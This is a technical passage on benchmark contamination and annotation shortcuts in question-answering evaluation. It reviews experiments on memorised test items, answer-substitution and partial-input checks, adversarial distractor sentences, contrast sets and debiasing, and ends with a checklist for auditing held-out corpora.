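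In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single inserted copy raised accuracy on PopQA and on two multiple-choice tests of common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. Models trained on 500 billion tokens generally remembered the inserted material less well. The final model had forgotten insertions made only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered insertions made only in the last quarter better than those spread throughout. To estimate the effect well, one therefore needs to know the size of the training text and when the copies appeared, as well as the number of copies.

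None of the inserted tests was a passage-based question-answering corpus. A model with the passage in front of it has a second way to reach the answer, which should limit what memory adds. Suppose a model can answer a share r of the questions by reading and remembers the answers to a share m, and the two are independent. Its score is then

r + (1 − r)·m.

With m = 0.3, a model that would score 80% by reading alone scores 86%, and one that would score 60% scores 72%. Memory adds 6 points to the first and 12 to the second, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. A model that could answer only 10% without memory, as might happen if it weren't given the passage, would gain 27 points.

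A model can recite a short memorized answer, as in many reading tests, more reliably than a long one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems for which the model writes out a solution. With 316 copies, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the choice of each word more random, cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. A model reciting a long solution has many more chances to go wrong than one reciting a reading answer such as "gravity".

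That experiment used large amounts of test text. Scores stayed near zero with up to 10 copies of the test and jumped at about 100, which would be around 2% of the largest model's training text. All the insertions in *Hubble* together made up 0.08% of the smaller training set. But scores can miss the effects of small amounts that other measures detect. After training on a single copy, almost all the models predicted the test text better than the fitted trend allowed for models trained without it, even with unlimited computing power.

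Neither experiment found much benefit for new questions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues saw small gains on PopQA items that had not been inserted and in some HellaSwag settings, but losses on WinoGrande. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. They take this as proof of memorisation. It is strong evidence that the high scores depended on the exact text, but weaker evidence that contamination never teaches a skill, because models this small could solve almost none of the problems to begin with.

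### Duplicates in different words

Training on reworded test items can raise scores on other items in the same test, at least in fine-tuning. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which are training items so close in content to a test item that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In a reading corpus, a semantic duplicate could be a reworded question about the same paragraph.

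They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, using embeddings to find candidate duplicates and a language model to judge them. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. A search for shared runs of 13 words, the method they attribute to GPT-3's developers, would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. Together, all the filters they tried removed only 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

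Exact matching probably works better on reading questions, which tend to repeat names and dates from the passage, than on programs, which can express one idea in many ways. Even so, these results make the GPT-3 audit less reassuring, because it may have missed reworded questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. Of the benchmarks they used, MuSR is the closest to reading comprehension. Its questions require several steps of reasoning about a story.

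| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the duplicated half | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| Regenerated semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 |

Olmo 3 improved as much on stories without duplicates as on the others, so it had learned something about solving MuSR puzzles in general. The researchers call this shallow generalisation because scores on a second set of detective puzzles did not rise. But the model scored close to chance on those puzzles, so they were a poor test of whether the skill carried over. The training answers also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and that reasoning may account for a good part of the gain.

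A further experiment mixed semantic duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at a "natural" rate of four per 10,000 examples for each test item. In all three models tested, accuracy on the half of the test items that had no duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. However, the rate came from MBPP, and the earlier search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment also duplicated 125 stories at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the data. On a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates gave almost no gain, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Contamination can therefore raise scores on one benchmark by about 10 points, but it would be a mistake to subtract that amount from scores on others.

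### Practice on the same kind of task

The gain on unduplicated stories is close to the fourth case, in which a model has had practice on similar tasks. *Task Contamination* (2023) found examples of several classification tasks in the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on Meta's LLaMA. Both did better than LLaMA on tasks with more than one such example. Developers include practice tasks to make models useful, so few people would call this cheating, but comparisons are unfair if one model has had much more practice than another.

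Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this for 56 models that had not been through a separate fine-tuning stage. They modelled accuracy A as

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the value of log C at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same computing power. The cutoff is November 2023 because by then developers had begun to report adding instructions and question-answer material to pretraining.

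They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and estimated θ again. The table gives the difference between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | Before the shared fine-tuning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

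None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The adjustment also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia scored no better than chance. After the same practice, all three followed nearly the same trend. As a check, the researchers gave copies of the older models extra practice, which put them 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU. Fine-tuning both groups removed the lead.

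The newer models' advantage came mostly from skill with the multiple-choice format, and memorised questions are unlikely to explain most of it. On ARC and HellaSwag, models usually rate each answer as a continuation of the question, without seeing the options as a list. In that form, newer models had practically no advantage. The large difference appeared only when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice.

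The MRQA shared task had a similar safeguard, because every team trained on the same six corpora. Anyone who can fine-tune the models under comparison can train them all on the same data before scoring them on held-out corpora. This evens out their training on the task but doesn't remove answers memorised in pretraining. It also measures how well a model performs after further training, which may not be relevant to someone who plans to use the model without fine-tuning.

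The choice of practice data is another problem. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that the same model can get quite different scores on reasoning tasks depending on the training set. Talmor and Berant saw the same effect with reading corpora. Repeating the adjustment with two or three different mixtures of practice data would show how much a comparison depends on that choice.

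### Asking without the passage

A simple way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to ask the questions without the passage. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *EpiQAL* with multiple-choice questions on research articles about neglected tropical diseases. Part A, one of the three parts, asks for facts stated in the article. Without the article, the average score of 14 models on Part A fell from 78% to 12%, so those questions depend on the text.

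Part B was less clear. The researchers also gave four of the models the wrong article. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Right article | Wrong article | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.2 | 45.4 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4 | 26.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0 | 13.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 67.1 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

Giving GPT-5-mini the article raised its score on Part B by only 2.5 points, so that score hardly measures reading. But it isn't evidence that the model memorised the test answers. The model may know enough about the diseases to answer without the article, or the question and options together may give the answer away. Testing with partial inputs can also expose this second problem in corpora no model has seen.

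A low score without the passage doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized answers from the test. Qwen3-32B scored exactly 0 on Part A without the article, although picking one option at random would score 31%. The prompt allowed for questions with no correct option, so the model probably selected nothing. With the wrong article, between 82% and 100% of answers on Parts A and C were empty. Testers should therefore ask for a best guess. Even then, a model may have memorized an answer that it gives only when the passage is included.

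Discarding every question a model answers correctly without the passage leaves questions that are likely to be harder and that differ from model to model. When comparing models, it is better to discard every question that any of them answered correctly without the passage, so that all are tested on the same set, and to report their scores on all the questions as well.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

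Testers can also change the passage so that memory and text disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this for the MRQA versions of Natural Questions and NewsQA:

1. Find questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. Choose a replacement of the same type from the other answers in the corpus.
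3. Replace every occurrence of the original answer in the passage.
4. Ask the question again, using only questions the model had answered correctly before the change.

In one example, the passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The altered version says Taiwan. A model that follows the text should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the United States fought. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of replacement answers, the memorisation ratio is

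M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time and the replacement 50% of the time, M is 0.29. M excludes the other 30%, which are different answers, so reporting all three shares is worthwhile.

A T5 model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the replacement answer in much more than half of cases, and it returned to the original answer in up to 20%. For a model trained on NewsQA, that second figure reached 75%. Larger models had higher memorisation ratios. Much of the memorisation came from fine-tuning, because the ratio was highest on questions the model had trained on or similar ones. The ratio was lower, but not negligible, on held-out corpora.

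The training method probably made the problem worse. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues trained T5 with one retrieved passage per question. When that passage lacked the answer, the model could learn to ignore it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) supports this explanation. It replaced the answer in every retrieved passage and found that models relied on memory more when fewer of their retrieved sets contained the answer. Fusion-in-Decoder, which processes many passages together, showed little memorisation when retrieval was good. The 75% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a current model treats a passage it is told to use.

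Some failures also come from flaws in the test. People asked to mark the answer in altered Natural Questions passages chose the replacement 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answers in unaltered passages. A model might also reject a false claim in a passage, such as a war with Taiwan, because it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. That is sensible unless the prompt says to answer from the passage alone. Using less famous facts and believable replacements reduces this problem.

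The method covers only answers that are easy to replace, which leaves out explanations, most yes/no questions and many inferences. A model that answers "Taiwan" can follow a text that contradicts its memory, but its score on the original test, where the text and its memory agreed, may still include questions it would have got wrong by reading alone.

### Writing questions about new documents

The most direct remedy is to use documents published after the models were trained. Wei, Min and colleagues collected 96 articles published in March 2026 in the journal they had used before, and had the same software write and check questions about them. Of the 14 models they tested, all except DeepSeek-V4-Flash were released before the articles. The table gives the average score of those 13 models on each set, and the rank correlation between the two sets for all 14.

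| Part | Original articles | March 2026 articles | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.1 | 77.6 | 0.94 |
| B | 51.7 | 52.8 | 0.95 |
| C | 48.8 | 48.3 | 0.96 |

The researchers conclude from the correlations that memorisation does not explain the results. The nearly unchanged averages are better evidence for this, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the models. If contamination added ten points to every score, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be exactly 1. In the earlier calculation with r and m, memorisation raised scores of 60 and 80 to 72 and 86, which narrowed the gap from 20 points to 14 but still ranked the better reader first.

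A high correlation can also hide one heavily contaminated model. For n models whose ranks differ by d₁, d₂ and so on between two tests, Spearman's rank correlation, without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose one of 14 models falls four places on the new test and the four below it each move up one. The squared differences in rank add up to 16 + 4 = 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/2,730 = 0.96. That is as high as any of the correlations for EpiQAL, even though the model that fell may have held its old rank entirely because it had memorized the old test.

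In another EpiQAL experiment, the researchers had a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write questions for 50 articles per part. The average score rose from 77% to 88% on Part A, but fell from 52% to 40% on Part B and from 49% to 37% on Part C. The rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 with the original ones. Changing the question writer moved the average scores by 11 or 12 points, so an absolute score depends on much more than contamination.

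The stable averages mainly suggest that having seen an article before does not help the models much. The original questions were also newly written for EpiQAL, so most of the models are unlikely to have trained on them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about SQuAD, whose questions and answers have been public for years. Each part has at most 96 new questions, so a single model's score is imprecise. The averages are steadier, but all the models answered the same questions, so a few unusually easy articles could hide an inflation of several points.

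New documents may also contain facts that were published earlier. An article from March 2026 can repeat the findings of earlier studies, and some of its text may already have been online as a preprint. The test also becomes less reliable over time, since the articles may be in the training data of later models.

An older model can help to separate contamination from a change in difficulty. Testers need documents from two periods, with questions written in the same way. They also need one model trained before both periods and another trained between them. Only the second could have seen the earlier documents, so the estimated inflation of its score is

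If a language model may have seen the test in pretraining, we can estimate the effect on its score by taking the difference between its scores on earlier and later documents (earlier minus later) and subtracting the same difference for an older model.

If the newer model scores 80 and 70 and the older one 65 and 61, the estimate is 10 − 4 = 6 points. This estimate assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally, which is more plausible if they are similar in ability. It also requires many more than 96 questions, because it combines the sampling errors of four scores.

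## Annotation artefacts that held-out corpora can share

An annotation artefact is a regularity left in a corpus by the writing process that lets a system find answers without doing the intended task. Researchers call a rule that exploits an artefact a shortcut. Shortcuts learned in training can still work on a held-out corpus, even one free of overlap and contamination, because the people who wrote its questions may have worked in much the same way as the writers of the training corpora.

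### How shortcuts arise

People who write questions with the passage on screen tend to reuse its words. Given the sentence "The river floods in April", most people would ask "When does the river flood?", so a system can find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and return the date in it. Answers also tend to cluster in early sentences, perhaps because question writers start at the top and stop when they have enough questions. If a passage names only one person, a system can answer a "who" question by returning that name, without using the rest of the question.

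In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested systems trained on SQuAD for seven shortcuts. Besides early answers and shared words, these include preferring short answers and preferring spans close to the question's words. Most of these shortcuts are reasonable hints, since answers in ordinary text often do appear near the question's words. They become a problem when a system follows them even where the text contradicts them.

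### Two ways for a held-out score to mislead

Suppose crowdworkers wrote the questions for two corpora with the passages in view, one about encyclopedia articles and one about local news. A system trained on the first corpus has learned to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and return the first person named in it. A passage in the second corpus reads "The council approved the bridge in March. Ana Ruiz inspected the bridge in June", and the question is "Who inspected the bridge?" The system answers "Ana Ruiz", and its success on an unseen corpus counts as generalisation. But it would give the same answer, wrongly, if the second sentence were "Ana Ruiz should have inspected the bridge in June, but Tom Berg went in her place."

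The opposite error occurs when the writing habits differ. Suppose a system has learned to prefer names near the start of a passage, and the held-out corpus consists of medical reports that end with their main finding. One report reads "Dr Okafor's trial ended in 2019 without a result. Dr Lind's trial later found that the drug works." Asked whose trial showed that the drug is effective, the system answers "Dr Okafor", which counts as poor reading. The system may be able to understand the second sentence, and a few examples with late answers might correct its preference for early names.

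Some arithmetic shows how large these errors can be. Let c be the share of a corpus's questions that a shortcut answers correctly, a a system's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. Its score is then

c·a + (1 − c)·b.

The table compares two hypothetical systems. One relies on the shortcut (a = 95%, b = 40%), and the other relies more on the text (a = 85%, b = 80%).

| Corpus | Share the shortcut answers | System that leans on the shortcut | Careful system |
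|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training corpus | 80% | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Held-out corpus written in a similar way | 75% | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Held-out corpus written differently | 30% | 56.5 | 81.5 |

On the similar corpus, both systems lose less than three points and seem to generalise. On the other corpus, the first system loses 27.5 points. Its accuracy on each kind of question is the same in all three rows, so the unfamiliar text doesn't seem to explain the loss.

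### Sen and Saffari's five corpora

Sen and Saffari looked for shortcuts in SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, QuAC and NewsQA. They trained a separate BERT-Base model on each corpus and tested all five models on every corpus. Each corpus included unanswerable questions. The table gives F1 scores, with a row for each training corpus and a column for each test corpus.

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
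|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On every corpus, the system trained on that corpus did best, as expected from Talmor and Berant's transfer results. On NewsQA, the system trained on NewsQA scored 60.1, the one trained on SQuAD scored 41.1, and the one trained on TriviaQA scored 10.5. Crowdworkers wrote the questions for both SQuAD and NewsQA, so the SQuAD system's success on NewsQA may come partly from shared writing habits and partly from a general ability to find answers. The table can't be used to separate the two.

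About half of the development questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, so a system that declined every question would score about 50. The four systems trained on other corpora scored between 39.4 and 53.5, so even the best hardly beat that baseline. These scores are therefore weak evidence for Sen and Saffari's view that SQuAD is one of the easier tests.

To look for reliance on shared words, Sen and Saffari computed the proportion of each question's words that also occur in its passage and counted how many of the five systems got the question right. More systems succeeded on answerable questions with high overlap, even though most had not trained on the corpus the questions came from. That alone could mean that such questions are easier for any reader. But systems were also less likely to decline unanswerable questions when overlap was high, which fits the idea that they treat shared words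 as evidence of an answer.

They also damaged the test questions and passages in several ways, without retraining the systems. The last column of the next table comes from a rule that only recognises names, dates and similar items. It returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first location for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what".

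| Corpus | Intact | Sentences shuffled | Only the question's first word | No question | First-word entity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |

SQuAD's score of 49.5 without a question is less alarming than it looks, because a system that always declined to answer would do as well. Sen and Saffari attribute the rise over the first-word score mainly to unanswerable questions. The 70.5 with shuffled sentences is weak evidence of a shortcut, since a person could also answer many of the questions from a single sentence, but it does mean that a high SQuAD score is poor evidence that a system can follow a whole paragraph. The Natural Questions result is more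 troubling, because one word of the question was enough for 68% of the usual score.

The entity rule reaches about half of the trained system's score on Natural Questions and QuAC. Unanswerable questions may also inflate its results. A simpler rule that always returns the first person scored 26.7 on SQuAD 2.0, although Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people are the answer to only 12.9% of the original SQuAD questions. Most of those points probably come from passages that name nobody, where the rule returns nothing and is scored as correct if the question is unanswerable.

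Sen and Saffari also replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random text from the same passages. The SQuAD system still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training. They conclude that some test questions must be trivial. A simpler explanation is that roughly 8,700 training questions kept their correct answers, and a network can learn a lot from those while the random errors largely cancel out.

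Their clearest example of an artefact involves negation. They changed questions such as "Who was the Norse leader?" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" and counted how often a system gave the original answer. The system trained on SQuAD did so less than 3% of the time, while the others kept 48% to 94% of their usual scores. The SQuAD system may have learned to decline questions containing negative words rather than to understand negation, since 85% of the SQuAD training questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable. In NewsQA the figures are 14% and 6%, so the same habit would make the system decline questions that mostly do have answers.

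### A test SQuAD passed and a test its systems failed

A partial-input baseline is a system that gets only part of the input, such as the passage without the question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) urged the makers of every new corpus to publish such baselines. Unlike Sen and Saffari, they trained a new network on each reduced version of a corpus.

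Networks answered many questions in some well-known corpora without seeing both the passage and the question. In Who-did-What, a system fills a gap in a news sentence by choosing from an average of about 3.5 names, using a second article about the same events. A network given only the second article picked the right name 52.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% when it also had the sentence. For missing verbs in the Children's Book Test, one network scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. Partial input worked much less well on SQuAD, where a network that scored 79.1 F1 on the full task got 14.8 from the passage alone and 4.0 from the question alone. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually well designed.

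A year earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had shown how easily systems trained on SQuAD could go wrong. They added one misleading sentence to the end of each passage, in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
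2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove sentences that conflict with the real answer.

Sixteen published systems averaged 75.4 F1 on the original passages and 36.4 on passages with an added sentence. That attack tried up to five versions of the sentence and kept the most damaging one for each system. With one version chosen at random, the average was 46.6. People scored 92.6 on the original passages and 89.2 with the randomly chosen version, so the added sentence misled few human readers.

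The two results are compatible. Matching words between question and passage requires both, so a system given only one of them can't use this shortcut. SQuAD could therefore pass Kaushik and Lipton's test even if systems can answer its questions by matching words.

### A shortcut that exists and a shortcut that a system uses

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, make the general point with SNLI, a corpus for natural language inference (NLI) in which each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. A system given both sentences can therefore get every label right without understanding either.

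"Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines" reports an artefact in the original SNLI that a model misses if it sees only the hypothesis. Such a model was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise, which should tell a person almost nothing, raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. A corpus can therefore contain artefacts even when a model given only part of the input scores poorly on it.

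A high score is also easy to over-interpret. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took inference examples that a partial-input network, or one that ignored word order, had labelled correctly. They edited the rest of the input so that the correct label changed, producing 600 new examples. A network trained on full inputs would keep giving the old label if it ignored the edited part.

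On the 300 edited SNLI examples, the full-input network averaged 73%, so it was plainly using the premise. But it scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, and was right only 42% of the time when the edit changed the label from "neutral" to "follows". The title's "they don't" is a little too strong, because the artefacts may still have influenced the network, although the edited examples could also be harder.

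In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of test to reading comprehension. They took SQuAD 2.0 questions that a system had answered, replaced part of the input with the matching part of a random example, and checked whether the system switched to "no answer". Twelve systems did so 97.6% to 99.5% of the time, which means few of them can have been using only half of the input.

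As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, the test cannot rule out word matching, the most worrying shortcut for SQuAD. A random question and passage have few words in common, so a system that only matches words would also score lower. The result does rule out a system that completely ignores one part of the input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses a more specific method, moving a single suspected cue within an example and checking whether the answer moves with it, which would show that the system is using that cue because nothing else in the example has changed.

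### Contrast sets

A contrast set tests for reliance on shortcuts, even ones nobody has identified. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. Because most of the wording stays the same, a system that relies on a superficial pattern will often repeat its old answer.

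In one passage from Quoref, a corpus of questions about what names and pronouns refer to, the secret agent Matt Helm is assigned to stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question asks who is armed. Changing the phrase to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets" changes the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze. For DROP, experts reversed the order of events, among other changes, because the original questions usually follow the order of the passage.

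Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a system answers the original and every altered version correctly. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES, and accuracy for BoolQ's yes/no questions. Each system was trained on the training set of the corpus it was tested on.

| Corpus | Original test | Altered examples | Consistency | Altered examples per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
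| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |

The edits made the questions somewhat harder for people too. Human scores fell by 6.8 points on Quoref and 3.0 on ROPES, so about half of the system's 15-point drop on Quoref may reflect harder questions. Consistency is also a demanding measure, since a system with an independent 80% chance of answering each of three questions correctly would get all three right only 51% of the time. Because the sets differ in size, consistency figures are not comparable across corpora.

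For most of the corpora, altering an example took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't prove that a system has the intended skill, because nobody can write every relevant variation. They advise against choosing edits by watching one system fail, because this would bias the set towards that system's weaknesses.

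### Whether held-out corpora expose shortcuts

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, collected popular systems trained on SQuAD and added some of their own. They ranked the systems by exact match on a held-out corpus, then by reliance on five known shortcuts. They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy between SQuAD questions that a shortcut can answer and those it can't.

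The table gives the agreement between the two rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last column is from a separate experiment, in which RoBERTa-Large was trained on each corpus and its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts was measured.

| Corpus | As a test: agreement with the ranking by shortcuts | As training data: average drop where shortcuts fail |
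|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdvQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (not held out) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Natural Questions and SearchQA were much worse at exposing reliance on shortcuts than SQuAD's own validation questions. Averaging all five held-out corpora gave an agreement of 0.76, barely better than SQuAD's 0.70. The top system on NewsQA or Natural Questions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the best available system. The comparison covers few systems, so only the large differences in agreement mean much.

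The corpora seem to share shortcuts, because systems never trained on SQuAD still did worse where SQuAD's shortcuts fail (last column). Systems trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA dropped about five times as much as those trained on SQuAD itself. Some of this may be ordinary difficulty, since a system trained on trivia is weaker on SQuAD in general and may lose most on the hardest questions. But TriviaQA was also the best test for exposing shortcuts, so a corpus that shares them can still be useful as a held-out test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting, such as the separators between SearchQA's snippets, explains some of the poor results.

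### Distracting text and newer models

Models from 2025 could still lose many points when given distracting text that resembled the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to MuSiQue and other tests, using either a random document or a text that a language model had written to resemble the question.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Text resembling the question |
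|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

Gemini lost 2.3 points with a random document and 49.9 with a similar text, so the resemblance mattered far more than the extra length. For DeepSeek-R1, the resemblance hardly mattered. This pattern is similar to the one seen in the attack on SQuAD, but the cause may differ. A distractor that states a false answer could mislead a careful reader who has no reason to trust one document over another, which is why Jia and Liang's check with people was valuable. The models are more than a year old, so these scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

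Ordinary editing has a smaller effect. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced test passages with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answers. On SQuAD, sixteen BERT-like systems lost at most 1.5% of their overall F1. On a set of 234 questions selected because such systems failed on the edited passages, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9%.

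Shortcuts may explain less of that fall than it seems. Wu and colleagues had people check 210 edited passages on which BERT-like systems had failed, and 14% no longer supported the right answer. If the 234 questions include a similar share of faulty cases, those cases alone could account for GPT-4o's loss of 7.3 points.

### Debiasing across corpora

Developers can try to train a system out of its shortcuts, which is known as debiasing. Wang and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, did this with ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained network, and five of the six MRQA training corpora, leaving out SearchQA. Their method has three parts:

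1. A deliberately limited "bias model" tries to answer each training question using only superficial patterns. If it is right, its confidence becomes the question's bias weight b. Otherwise b is 0.
2. A teacher network trained on the corpus assigns a probability to each possible start and end of the answer. The method flattens these probabilities more when b is higher.
3. A student network learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities from the teachers for all five corpora.

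The usual way to flatten probabilities is to raise each to the power 1 − b and rescale them to sum to 1. If a teacher gives two candidates 0.9 and 0.1 and b is 0.8, they become about 0.61 and 0.39. The student is therefore trained to be less certain when a shortcut would have been enough.

The bias models marked 74.5% of examples as biased in HotpotQA, 64.8% in Natural Questions, 61.9% in SQuAD, 58.1% in TriviaQA and 31.8% in NewsQA. These shares don't measure how many questions a normal system answers by shortcut, because a question that a crude rule can answer may also be easy to answer by reading.

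| Test | Trained on SQuAD, F1 | Debiased on SQuAD | Debiased on five corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 85.9 | 86.5 | 87.4 |
| Most damaging added sentence | 59.4 | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| Random added sentence | 69.1 | 70.4 | 71.5 |

The gains are small, and it is unclear how much of them comes from debiasing, because the five-corpus system also had more varied training data and was not compared with a system trained on the same five corpora without the flattening step. When Wang and Lee re-examined 100 of the original system's errors on the altered passages, they found that the five-corpus system had corrected seven, including four of the 61 they attributed to word matching. All three tests use SQuAD questions, so the experiment provides no evidence about held-out corpora.

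Mikula and colleagues tested debiased systems on held-out corpora. The methods often reduced reliance on a shortcut but lowered the held-out score, and some systems improved on held-out corpora while relying on a shortcut more. We would expect this if the corpora share the shortcut. Debiasing can also damage useful skills, so a lower held-out score doesn't prove that the shortcut had inflated the earlier one. A developer who chooses a debiasing method by its held-out average could easily reject one that reduced reliance on the shortcut as intended.

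### Checks to run on each held-out corpus

1. Compare how people wrote the training and held-out questions. For each corpus, measure the share of question words that occur in the passage, which sentence holds the answer, and how many names or dates of the right type the passage contains. Similar figures are a warning that shortcuts may carry over.

2. Score a few crude rules on every corpus: always decline, return the first entity that fits the question word, and return the entity nearest to the question's words. Report answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so that refusals can't pass for reading.

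3. Train partial-input baselines on the held-out corpus's own training set, if it has one, with the passage alone and with the question alone. Keep these networks out of the main comparison. A high score calls for the further checks below, and a low one doesn't make them unnecessary.

4. Split the held-out questions by whether each crude rule answers them, and report every system's score on both parts. Sen and Saffari recommend discarding the easy part. Keeping it but reporting it separately seems better, because real users also ask easy questions. Have people answer a sample from both parts, since a gap that people show too is probably a matter of difficulty.

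5. Add a misleading sentence to at least 200 passages, and move the answer sentence in another 200. Ask people to confirm that the answers still hold. If a system's score falls much further than theirs, it depends on the cue that changed.

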